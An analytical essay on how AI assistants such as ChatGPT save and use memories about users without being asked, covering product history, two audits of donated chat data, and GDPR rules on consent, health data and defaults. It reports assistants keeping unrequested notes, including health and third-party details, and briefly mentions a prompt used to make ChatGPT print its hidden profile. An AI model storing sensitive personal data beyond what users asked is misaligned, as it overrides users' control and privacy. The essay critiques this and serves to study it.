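# Notices, Defaults and Consent for Actions AI Assistants Take About Users Unasked

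## What assistants do about users without being asked

Early versions of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini kept nothing between conversations, so someone who explained a nut allergy on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Since 2024 their developers have added memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps and can use in later conversations. Users supply a little of it deliberately, by typing something like "remember that I'm vegetarian". The assistant selects the rest itself from conversations about other things. Newer systems also merge months of conversations into a profile that they keep revising.

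Companies therefore hold facts about users that the users never asked them to keep. They have to decide what to tell users and when, whether to get agreement first, and what should happen to users who never open the settings. Data-protection law covers some of these decisions. Behavioural economists have evidence on how people respond to pre-set options, and interface researchers have evidence on which notices people read. But writing a good notice also requires knowing what the assistant does, which has changed a good deal in under three years.

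### Self-initiated actions

A self-initiated action is something an assistant does about a user without being asked. Suppose a first-time user asks an assistant for a week of dinner recipes and mentions that they take an antidepressant, in case any ingredient is a problem. The assistant writes the recipes and also saves a note, "User takes an antidepressant", for future conversations.

The user offered the medication as a reason to choose some ingredients over others, so recipes that take it into account are simply a good answer. The note, however, makes a remark meant for one conversation available in all of them. The case is plausible. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella's June 2026 analysis of donated ChatGPT data, uses two very similar illustrations: a stored note that someone has depression and takes Lexapro, an antidepressant, and a detail from a chat about dinner ideas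 that silently resurfaces when the same person wants help with work or finances. The note in the recipe case is also special-category data, which Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, protects more strictly than other personal data. This category includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

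The simplest action an assistant takes without being asked is saving a single memory. Memory synthesis runs in the background, combining many past conversations into an updated picture of the user, and it can produce statements that nobody typed. For example, one mention of an antidepressant and a few questions about sleep could become "User is managing depression", although doctors also prescribe antidepressants for other conditions.

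Using a memory is a separate action from keeping it, and often the one people notice. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, described giving ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asking for the dog in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. On another occasion, Willison was testing whether a model could work out where a photo had been taken, realised that it could get the town from earlier chats, and had to rerun the experiment. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) sets the pelican story beside a sadder one from about a decade earlier, when Facebook showed a man an automatic "Year in Review" video he had not asked to see, which included his own photos of his smiling daughter, who had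 recently died of cancer.

Memory can shape what an assistant looks up as well as what it writes. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, ChatGPT may use remembered details such as location or diet to word a web search. Depending on plan and region, it may also draw on files in the user's Library (ChatGPT's file store) and on content from connected apps such as Gmail. A user who connects a Gmail account has agreed to some use of its contents, but has not asked for an old email to influence an answer about holiday plans. Similarly, switching memory on permits a whole class of actions without requesting any particular one, so each save still counts as self-initiated. Some users never made even that choice, because memory was on by default.

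The definition covers more than memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list a model that estimates from behaviour whether an account holder is under 18 (January 2026), automatic saving of uploaded files to the Library (March) and an always-on agent called a "dot" that texts its owner unprompted (October). When the company began testing advertisements in February 2026, it used past chats and memories to choose them for users who had ad personalisation enabled. However, there is more evidence about memory than about these other features, and several of them use memory.

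### Telling, asking and giving controls

Companies tend to treat offering users controls as the same thing as giving them notice or getting their consent. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) repeats the phrase "You're in control", then mostly explains how to switch memory off and delete things. Those controls exist, but they are not evidence that a given user knows what ChatGPT has saved or agreed to have it saved.

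Disclosure means telling the user, in any form and at any time, what the assistant does or has done. Examples are a label under an answer, a line in a privacy policy and a page of saved notes. Asking means the assistant waits for a yes before it acts. A control, such as a switch or a delete button, lets users change or undo something, but it helps only those who realise they have a reason to use it. Garimella points out that users can delete memories afterwards, "but only if you know to look".

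In the recipe case, the assistant could notify the user with a line reading "Saved: you take an antidepressant" or ask permission with "Shall I remember this for next time?" With only a delete button three menus down, the assistant does neither. Asking can also fail to inform new users if they think "remember" means for the next ten minutes rather than the next two years.

Since June 18, 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose when it must ask them before using connected apps: always, before making any change, or only before important changes. The memory release two weeks earlier let users return to the older list of saved notes, but OpenAI announced no option to approve each save.

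A default is what happens if the user makes no choice. Every switch has a default because it has to start in some position. Salience is how strongly something draws attention compared with what surrounds it. The same two words are much more salient in a box that blocks the screen than beside seven recipes.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. OpenAI said users could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific "or let it pick up details itself", so it could save details without a request from the start. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of how the feature developed, dates the launch to April 2024 and calls this first system "saved memories".

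*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT saves a memory, using records that its users can download. The language model behind ChatGPT has a tool for memory, named "bio". When the model picks out a detail in a user's message that may be useful later, it sends the tool a short note about it. The tool stores the note and returns a confirmation, "model set context updated". In later chats, the notes can go into the model's context, the text it reads before replying.

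So every save happened at a definite point in the conversation, just after the message that triggered it, and a designer could show a notice there. OpenAI seems not to have done so in the first test. In September 2024, citing feedback from that test, the company announced a "Memory updated" label. Users who hovered over it could click through to everything ChatGPT had saved and delete what they didn't want. This is a just-in-time notice, which appears when the action happens. Saves in ChatGPT were probably at their most visible with this label.

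On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. OpenAI now describes this as the first version of "dreaming", a background process that goes through chat history and curates memory automatically. There is no obvious place to put a label, because no single message causes the update and the user may not be looking at the screen when it happens.

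The new material also had no list to browse. Willison had been able to look through the older notes and delete the unhelpful ones, but seeing the new profile required pasting in a prompt, found through another user, that told ChatGPT to print its hidden summary word for word. A model's printout of its own context is not a perfect record, but this one had details that would be hard to invent. It included the age of Willison's account in weeks, the average message length, a particular fondness for pelicans, and ratings of the last 121 messages, with 30 marked as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad. Willison cites tests by Johann Rehberger indicating that ChatGPT puts a summary like this into every new chat.

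The change also undermined the older notice. Someone who had learned that "Memory updated" meant something had been saved could now see no label and wrongly conclude that nothing would carry over.

In a smaller step, ChatGPT began ranking saved memories automatically on October 15, 2025, using factors such as recency and how often the user brings up a topic, and moving less important ones into the background. OpenAI presented this as a way to avoid the "memory full" state, which was a nuisance. But a full memory had also been one of the few things that gave ordinary users a reason to open the list and read it.

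Some changes gave users more visibility. In January 2026 ChatGPT began showing past chats as sources when it used them to answer a question about earlier conversations, and in May OpenAI added a Sources icon on all consumer plans. Tapping the icon under a response shows relevant saved memories, past chats and custom instructions, plus files and emails for some paying users. These features disclose information when ChatGPT uses it, not when it saves it. OpenAI acknowledges that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response.

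On June 4, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out its Dreaming V3 memory system, first to paying users in the United States. Earlier versions of dreaming supplemented the saved notes, but this one is the foundation of memory, and the notes remain as a legacy option. It reads across many conversations, selects details to keep and automatically rewrites its entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users get one notice inside the product, when the upgrade reaches their account. For later updates, OpenAI points them to Sources and to a new memory summary page, where they can read and correct an overview. OpenAI says the overview may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Users of the 2024 system could read a full list of separate notes,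 but the summary page offers no equivalent.

In late 2024, when the user asking for recipes mentions an antidepressant, a "Memory updated" label appears in the same conversation, while the remark is still fresh and easy to connect to the label. In mid-2025, the same remark can enter a profile without a label. Under the 2026 system, the user is most likely to discover this when a later answer touches on mood or medication, if they tap the Sources icon beneath it and the right source is there. By then, they may not recall mentioning the antidepressant.

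This follows from the choice to synthesise in the background, which not every design does. In a later post, Willison described an early version of memory in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that consisted of two tools, one for searching past conversations and one for fetching recent ones. Each use appeared as a step in the chat, so the user could see when Claude went back to earlier conversations.

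### Two audits of saved memories

Dash and colleagues studied how often ChatGPT saves something without a request, and what it saves. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated them to the study. The histories of 65 participants contained memories, 2,050 in all.

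To find saves that users had requested, Dash and colleagues searched the user's message before each save for words such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". They found such words in 84 cases (4%), from 25 people, and count the other 96% as saves that ChatGPT made unilaterally.

A keyword search misses requests such as "keep in mind that I'm allergic to nuts". The terms the paper lists are English, while 30 of the 65 people with memories mostly used other languages, which could hide a fair number of requests. The search can also wrongly count "how do I save money" as an instruction. Even if the true share of requests were five times the measured one, four in five saves would still be unasked.

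Garimella found a similar result using a different method and a much larger, more international collection, which includes users from India, Brazil and Pakistan. Of about 1,200 people who donated their ChatGPT exports, 766 had at least one memory, for a total of 12,112 memories. GPT-5, a language model, labelled each one, and only 0.6% showed any sign of an explicit request. Garimella calls the work a first pass, done in a few hours for under ten dollars, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. I would not read much into the difference between 0.6% and 4%, because the two studies looked for requests in such different ways.

 

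Both figures seem inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that saved memories "relied on strong cues" such as an instruction to remember a trip. If these cues were usually instructions, requests would account for far more than a few percent of the entries.

About 65% of the memories in Garimella's collection record nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, another language model, to compare each entry with the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. These figures are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74%.

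Sensitive data looks much more common when counted by person than by entry. Health information appears in roughly 4% of all entries, but Dash and colleagues found it in the memories of 35% of participants (about 23 people, if the percentage refers to the 65 who had memories), and 54% had special-category data of some kind. Few entries are sensitive, but many people have at least one because a regular user accumulates dozens of entries. A company that reported only the share of sensitive entries would make the problem look much smaller than it is for users.

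Garimella also found identifying details about people other than the user in 703 memories, belonging to 205 of the 766 users (27%). The details include children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of ex-partners. A notice to the user does not reach these people.

Users also cannot always predict from what they typed what an assistant will note about them. When GPT-4o judged the entries in the Dash study against each user's full history, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% is an artefact, since GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded, but some entries were guesses. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana and got the memory "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess. The same kind of guess about someone who asked about a drug would amount to a diagnosis.

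OpenAI's stated policy has shifted over the same period. In February 2024 the company said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users explicitly asked. The October 2026 help page warns, "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT." The audits suggest that this warning is more accurate than the 2024 statement. Garimella found notes listing several psychiatric drugs with their doses.

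Neither sample represents ChatGPT users as a whole. Heavy users have had more time to accumulate sensitive notes, which raises the figures, but people with the most to hide may decline to donate their chats, which would lower them. A bigger limitation is that the two audits, the best evidence available, counted only saved notes, the entries that the bio tool writes. These were always the easiest part of ChatGPT's memory to see. Neither audit examined the profile that dreaming synthesises.

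### What automatic memory is for

OpenAI wants memory to carry useful context from one chat to the next, respect preferences and constraints, and stay current. Its examples are persuasive but limited. In one, a diver asks what equipment an underwater flash requires. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist, and the diver has to work out what fits. With memory, it recommends a specific part for the camera and housing the diver already owns. In another, a user back home from Singapore asks for a late takeaway, and ChatGPT relies on an outdated memory and suggests restaurants in Singapore.

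The argument for saving information without a request is that people are bad at predicting what will matter. OpenAI likens using the 2024 system to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. First-time users are the least likely to type "remember this" because they don't know it does anything, so a system that waited for instructions would serve them worst.

OpenAI reports that the new system did better than its predecessors on all three aims. Those evaluations test whether ChatGPT recalls the right fact and applies it properly, but not whether the user knew the fact was on file or would have agreed to it. A system could therefore score perfectly and still surprise its users. Even Willison, who intensely disliked the 2025 profile, thought that information from earlier chats was "clearly useful in some situations", though he wanted it confined to separate projects.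 OpenAI released that option in August 2025.

The recipe user might welcome the note about the antidepressant next week, when they ask for more recipes and don't have to explain again. It would be less welcome in a conversation about a job application. Asking permission before every save would let the user decide, but the questions would be frequent. In the conversations where Dash and colleagues found memories, ChatGPT saved something about once every eleven messages. Asking only about special-category data would mean roughly one question every 160 messages, if the assistant could recognise such data. GPT-4o's 74% agreement with the human labellers suggests that it would miss some.

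## What data-protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly settles whether an assistant may save a note about an antidepressant without asking. It applies to companies established in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer services, paid or free, to people in the EU. The official text on EUR-Lex defines processing as any operation on personal data, including recording, storing, combining, retrieving and using it. Saving a note, merging it into a profile and using it in a later answer are therefore separate operations, and the company needs a justification for each. The regulation calls the company a controller because it decides why and how the data is processed. The person the data is about is the data subject.

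Lawyers have long argued about whether a trained AI model contains personal data, but that dispute mostly doesn't affect an assistant's memories. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that what a model learned in training is stored in billions of parameters, whereas an application usually keeps memories in storage that it can search by user, much like a customer database. The ordinary data-protection duties apply to memories stored this way.

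No court seems to have ruled on assistant memory yet. Lawyers therefore have to reason from judgments about a social network, an online lottery and a phone company, and they do not always reach the same conclusion.

### Choosing a legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds, called legal bases, on which a company may process personal data. Three do not apply to OpenAI remembering what people eat, because no statute requires it, nobody's life depends on it, and the company is not performing a public task. The remaining three are contract, legitimate interests and consent.

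The contract basis covers processing that a company needs in order to perform a contract with the user. Writing the recipes fits, because the user asked for them. Saving the remark for later fits only if it is "necessary", a word the EU Court of Justice interprets very strictly. The leading judgment is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), from July 2023. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had objected to Meta combining people's Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. Under the ruling, available in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), contract is a basis only for processing that is "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to the contract. It is not enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the terms of service. The company has to show that it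 had no workable, less intrusive way to deliver the main thing it promised.

The Court added that personalised content, though useful, did not appear necessary for a social network, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. This reasoning counts against treating memory as necessary for an AI assistant, since ChatGPT worked without memory for over a year and still answers questions for people who switch it off. In January 2025 the Court reasoned similarly in *Mousse* (C-394/23), about a French railway company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". It held that addressing customers by title in commercial messages was not indispensable to selling them a train journey.

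Some lawyers think the Court went too far. National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary for the performance or conclusion of a contract?* criticises it for assessing the facts of personalisation when it normally only interprets the law. The article adds that companies usually have objective reasons for dropping the non-personalised version of a product, and that a regulator could now, without much justification, treat that version as workable. The facts also differ, since Meta gathered data from across the web, whereas a saved memory usually comes from something the user typed into the same service. However, according to Clifford Chance's *ECJ in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay between EU competition law and data protection enforcement* (2023), the reasoning appears to extend to other dominant online services.

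The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepted in its 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services that personalisation can be an intrinsic part of a service. Whether it is depends on what the service is, how the company promotes it, what an average user expects and whether the service could work without personalisation. The contract might therefore justify saving data in a diary companion sold on its ability to remember. It would also justify acting on a user's instruction to "remember that I'm vegetarian", because remembering is then the service requested. It is much harder to use the contract to justify saves that nobody requested, which are the great majority.

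Legitimate interests is a more flexible basis, with three conditions. The company needs a lawful interest, the processing has to be necessary for it, and the user's interests and rights must not override it. Making an assistant more useful probably meets the first condition. In the *Meta* case, the Court did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example.

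The test for necessity is whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less restrictive means. One alternative is to save things only on request. OpenAI's argument that people cannot predict what will matter is a good reply to that. But it does little to rule out other alternatives, such as keeping recipe memories inside a recipe project or deleting unused memories after some months, which would sacrifice little of the usefulness.

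The balancing of interests depends heavily on what users reasonably expect. The Court held that even though Facebook was free, its users could not reasonably expect Meta to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Using memories to choose advertisements would therefore be hard to justify on this basis in the EU. The Court also doubted that product improvement could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing and that users did not expect it.

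The GDPR requires disclosure in its own right, and a company that discloses badly also weakens its case for saving anything without consent, because users who have never heard of the memory feature may be surprised that information carries over. A user who saw "Memory updated" a few minutes ago can hardly be surprised by this.

Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a company that reuses data for a new purpose without consent must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Remembering a user's nut allergy for next week's recipes does well on these criteria, while bringing up a remark about medication in a conversation about a job application does badly on nearly all of them.

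The third possibility is consent. A company that relies on it does not have to show that saving something is necessary, and may ask to save it merely because that would be handy. But the company has to meet strict conditions and cannot keep another legal basis as a backup. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the EDPB rejects switching to legitimate interests after the consent turns out to be invalid.

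Legitimate interests looks like the most defensible legal basis for saving an ordinary note, such as a preference for short answers, without being asked, provided the user finds out about it. For the note about the antidepressant, the company needs more than a legal basis.

### Health data and inferred facts

Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from processing special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories include health data, ethnic origin, trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data used to identify a person. The note "User takes an antidepressant" is health data on any reading. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024), the Court of Justice held that data from online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even when no prescription was needed and the buyer might have been ordering for someone else. The antidepressant note is a clearer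 case because it identifies the user as the patient.

The ban also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred from data that is not itself sensitive. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they could include a partner's name. The Court held that publication fell under Article 9 because readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name. The *Meta* judgment added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. So if memory synthesis infers "User is managing depression" from a drug the person takes for migraines, the entry is still health data.

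Wrong entries raise a separate problem, because Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly infers that the user is no longer allergic to gluten, and the mistake shapes every later recommendation. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, a UK regulator's report also raises the concern that inaccurate information in a system's memory can do damage at scale.

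Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning about deduction extends. A request for halal recipes hints at religion, and a question about wheelchair ramps hints at disability. If every hint counts, Article 9 covers a large part of ordinary conversation, so some lawyers would limit it to cases where the company draws the inference or is likely to. Others point out that the Court has repeatedly chosen the more protective reading. For memory, the dispute concerns a fairly narrow set of notes, such as "User prefers halal recipes." It doesn't extend to "User is Muslim," because the system has already made the deduction and recorded it.

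Background synthesis also risks bringing ordinary data under the ban. In the *Meta* case, the Court said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A process that reads months of chats will almost certainly come across something sensitive, even if a language model can separate the items at least roughly, as a defender of synthesis might argue. Over half of the participants in the Dash study had special-category data even in their saved notes, which were only a small selection from the chats.

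Article 9 has no exception for contract or legitimate interests. It has one for data that people have manifestly made public, but the Court limits this to people who deliberately chose to show the data to an unlimited audience. Sharing something in a private chat does not meet that test. The health-care exception depends on professional secrecy. That leaves explicit consent as the only realistic exception for a general-purpose assistant.

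Read literally, this rule is a problem even for the recipes, because the assistant processes health data as soon as it reads the message. One sensible view is that users who mention their medication so that the assistant will consider it have explicitly agreed to that use. A stricter lawyer would want a formal statement of consent. On either view, mentioning the medication does not amount to agreeing that the assistant may keep a lasting note of it.

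A company that doesn't want to seek consent for saving sensitive data can choose not to save it. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discusses a similar approach in a January 2026 report on AI agents. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the ICO warns that explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people can use the system without handing over sensitive data. If a company cannot get valid consent, the ICO recommends considering technical measures that restrict what the system infers or uses.

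But filters make mistakes, as GPT-4o's classification of memories in the Dash study suggests. A company that relies on a filter will probably keep some health notes that no exception covers. Article 9 sets no acceptable error rate, although regulators consider a company's precautions when deciding on a fine.

### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what the person wants, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds duties about proving consent, presenting the request for it and letting the person withdraw it. For the recipe user, each condition rules out a design that a product team might otherwise choose.

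Consent is freely given only if the user can refuse without detriment. An assistant that withheld the recipes until the user agreed to a permanent medication note would fail this test, because it can write recipes without keeping the note. Article 7(4) specifically addresses this kind of bundling. The *Meta* ruling holds that users can validly consent to processing by a dominant company, but that dominance is an important factor in whether their choice was free, and that the company must prove it was.

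Specific consent means consent to a particular purpose. A user who agrees that the assistant may remember a drug for future recipes has not agreed that it may use that information to choose advertisements. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company also needs fresh consent if its processing changes considerably. For example, a user's agreement in 2024 to let ChatGPT keep a list of short notes would not obviously cover a 2025 system that drew on every past conversation, or the 2026 one that rewrites its entries in the background.

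To give informed consent, a user needs to know at least who is asking, what each operation is for, what kind of data it involves and that they can withdraw consent. "Shall I remember this for next time?" fails this test because it doesn't mention that the note contains health information, that the note could affect conversations on any topic, or how to withdraw. This legal minimum is lower than real understanding, which "Getting meaningful consent from novice users" discusses.

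The leading case on unambiguous consent is *Planet49* (C-673/17), from October 2019. A German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that would track people for advertising. The Court held that this was not valid consent, because someone who leaves a ticked box alone may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to the cookies.

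A memory setting that is on by default is equivalent to a pre-ticked box, so a company cannot claim that users who left it on have consented. The company has to rely on contract or legitimate interests instead, and it has no exception under Article 9 for health data.

Article 7(1) requires the company to prove consent. This is a demanding requirement, as *Orange Romania* (C-61/19, November 2020) shows. Orange, a phone company, kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated, beside a ticked box, that the customer had been informed of this and had agreed to it. But sales staff had sometimes ticked the box themselves before the customer signed, and customers who refused had to say so in writing on a separate form. The Court held that a signed contract did not prove consent if the company had ticked the box, if the wording could mislead people into thinking they had no choice,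 or if the extra form made it unduly hard to refuse.

A conversational assistant could easily repeat Orange's mistake. It might ask in passing whether it may remember the antidepressant, and the user might reply, "sure, and can you make Thursday vegetarian?" If the model records this as agreement to the memory, even though the "sure" may have been about something else, the company's only evidence of consent is a record its own software wrote, much like a consent box ticked by a salesperson. A separate button, with a log of the on-screen wording and the time of the tap, provides far better evidence.

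Before the user agrees, the company must also tell them that they can withdraw consent, and it must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. A design that takes one tap to save information but five menus to delete it does not meet this requirement.

Because the note is about health, consent must also be explicit. The EDPB takes this to mean an express statement, so a user who just keeps typing has not given explicit consent. A button such as "Yes, save this health information", placed under the exact text of the note and next to an equally prominent "No", would probably be enough. Article 8 requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13.

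### Informing users and the people they mention

The duty to inform applies whichever legal basis the company picks. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and easy to find, in clear and plain language. Under Article 13, it must include who the controller is, the purposes and legal basis, any legitimate interests the controller relies on, who receives the data, how long the controller will keep it (or how it decides), and the user's rights.

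The deadline depends on where the information came from.

| Situation | When the company must inform the person |
|---|---|
| It collects data from the person directly (Article 13) | At the time it obtains them |
| It wants to reuse data for a different purpose (Articles 13(3) and 14(4)) | Before the reuse begins |
| It gets data from another source (Article 14) | Within a reasonable period, at most one month |
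| It uses data from another source to communicate with the person (Article 14) | By the first communication at the latest |

A company can reasonably argue that a privacy policy someone read at sign-up covers a memory the assistant writes eight months later. Articles 13 and 14 require information about the processing, and neither mentions a notice for each item. Article 13(4) also removes the duty to inform where the person "already has the information". If the policy clearly described memory, and memory has worked the same way since, the company may have satisfied the letter of Article 13 at sign-up.

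But the argument has several weaknesses. People who joined ChatGPT in 2023 did so before memory existed, so the policy in place at the time could not have described it. OpenAI needs to tell them about any new purpose before it starts using their data for it, and silently editing the policy page is a poor way to do that.

Vague wording is another problem. The regulators' transparency guidelines, which the EDPB's predecessor revised in 2018 and the EDPB later endorsed, cite the statement that a company may use personal data "to offer personalised services" as bad practice, because the reader cannot tell what the personalisation involves. A policy has much the same defect if it never mentions lasting notes about health or profiles assembled from many conversations.

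The guidelines also recommend layered privacy notices. The first layer should contain the purposes, the controller's identity, the person's rights, and whatever processing affects people most or would surprise them. Details can go in later layers. An unrequested note about an antidepressant is a strong candidate for the first layer. The guidelines also describe "push" notices, which appear when they become relevant, and "pull" methods such as dashboards, which people can consult at any time. Because long-term users will probably not recall what a service told them at the start, the guidelines recommend that companies consider reminders. The guidelines are not statute, so a company could depart from them, but it would be disagreeing with the regulators who decide whether to fine it.

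Inferred memories may have a stricter timetable. In *Másdi* (C-169/23, November 2024), a case about Hungarian Covid certificates, the Court applied Article 14 to data that an authority had generated itself, because the authority had not collected them from the person. If the same logic applies to an assistant, an inferred memory such as "User is managing depression" would fall under Article 14 rather than Article 13. The company would have to inform the user within a month or, if a later reply to the user relies on the entry, by the time of that reply. It is open to argument whether a chat reply is a "communication" under this rule, and whether a user who typed the remarks behind the inference, but never the conclusion, "already has the information". ChatGPT's Sources icon could at best meet the deadline for users who tap it.

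A sign-up policy can serve as the background notice for routine notes about preferences. It could not be enough on its own for the note about the antidepressant, because Article 9 requires asking the user, not just informing them.

Article 14 also covers people who have never used the assistant. When someone writes that her ex-husband has lost his job, the company obtains personal data about him from someone else. Garimella's analysis suggests this is common. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so the woman may tell her assistant what she likes, but the exemption does not cover the company that stores what she says.

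The company will often have no way to contact the ex-husband, and tracking him down to tell him would invade his privacy further. Article 14(5) waives the duty where informing someone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the company protects the person's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information. That probably excuses the missing notice, but it does not lift the ban in Article 9. The *Meta* ruling applies that ban to sensitive information about "any other natural person", and a user cannot consent on behalf of a sister with bipolar disorder. The safest course for a company is not to save such a note, even if it would be useful when the user next asks for advice about her.

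### Data protection by default

Even a company with a valid legal basis and an excellent notice has to justify its default settings. Article 25(2) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires a company to process, by default, only the data it needs for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it.

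Whether memory must be off until the user turns it on depends on how one describes the purpose of using the data. If the purpose is to answer the user's current question, a lasting note is unnecessary and memory should be off by default. If the purpose is to give better answers across conversations, some memory is necessary by definition, and a company could defend leaving it on. Both readings are arguable, but the second would let a company justify almost anything by describing its purpose broadly enough.

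Article 5 limits that move by requiring purposes to be specified and explicit. The ICO's agentic AI report lists new risks that include overly broad purposes for general-purpose agents and processing beyond what a task needs. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO wants companies to define purposes for each stage of processing and not to process information "just because" it might be useful one day. OpenAI's case for automatic memory comes uncomfortably close to arguing that information might be useful one day.

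Article 25(2) still constrains a company that wins the argument about purpose. Cooking preferences may be necessary for personalised recipes, but that doesn't make it necessary to use them in a conversation about work or to keep them forever. It is also hard to see why personalisation would need a count of the user's "bad" messages, like the one in Willison's profile. For the recipe user, the most defensible default would be a memory that stores everyday preferences for a limited time, uses them only in related conversations and leaves out the antidepressant unless the user explicitly agrees. Whether even everyday preferences should be remembered by default is disputed, and ChatGPT has had a different default in Europe, which the next section examines.

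### The law in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The changes are not yet final. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows them in a marked-up text of the regulation. One would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests when developing and operating AI systems, as long as the user's interests do not override theirs and people have an unconditional right to object. Since memory is arguably part of operating an assistant, this change would strengthen the case for saving ordinary notes without consent.

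Another proposal would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove the data once it found them or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop them from affecting the system's output. Because a memory is meant to affect output, this exception would help much less in the antidepressant example.

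The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their own version on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they rejected a narrower definition of personal data. Their amendments on sensitive data concern biometric verification and training AI models, neither of which is the same as remembering a user. The privacy group noyb nevertheless objected to "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament could not begin until Parliament had settled its own position, so for now companies have to work with the GDPR as it stands.

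The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act barely address what an assistant remembers about its users. Providers must make sure people know that they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must inform those people, and other rules cover labelling deepfakes and some published text. A provider can meet the first of these duties by telling users "you are chatting with an AI", without disclosing what the AI keeps. The rule on emotion recognition could cover an assistant that inferred moods from someone's voice, but not one that saves a typed remark.

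The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date Article 50 starts to apply. Lawmakers negotiated changes to the act during 2026, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes a provisional agreement they intended to adopt before that date. The argument over Article 50 was about giving existing systems extra time to comply with the duty on generated content. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides, describes one proposal to cut that extra time to three months. None of this changes what a company must tell users about memory, and Article 50 expressly leaves other transparency duties in place.

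The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with similar rules on all five questions. The most relevant official document is the January report from the regulator, the ICO, though it is explicitly not guidance. The report singles out personal assistants because they concentrate so much information in one place. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ten include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their commitments are welcome but do not address memory; according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, they are about explaining the use of personal data in training and helping people exercise their rights.

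On the same day, the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents, with a deadline of November 20. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists security, logging and who counts as the controller among the themes, and expects the answers to feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. A week before the deadline, the ICO published *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on advertising in the age of AI agents, with sections on user choice and on profiling, inferences and special-category data. Those sections matter most to companies that use what an assistant remembers to choose advertisements.

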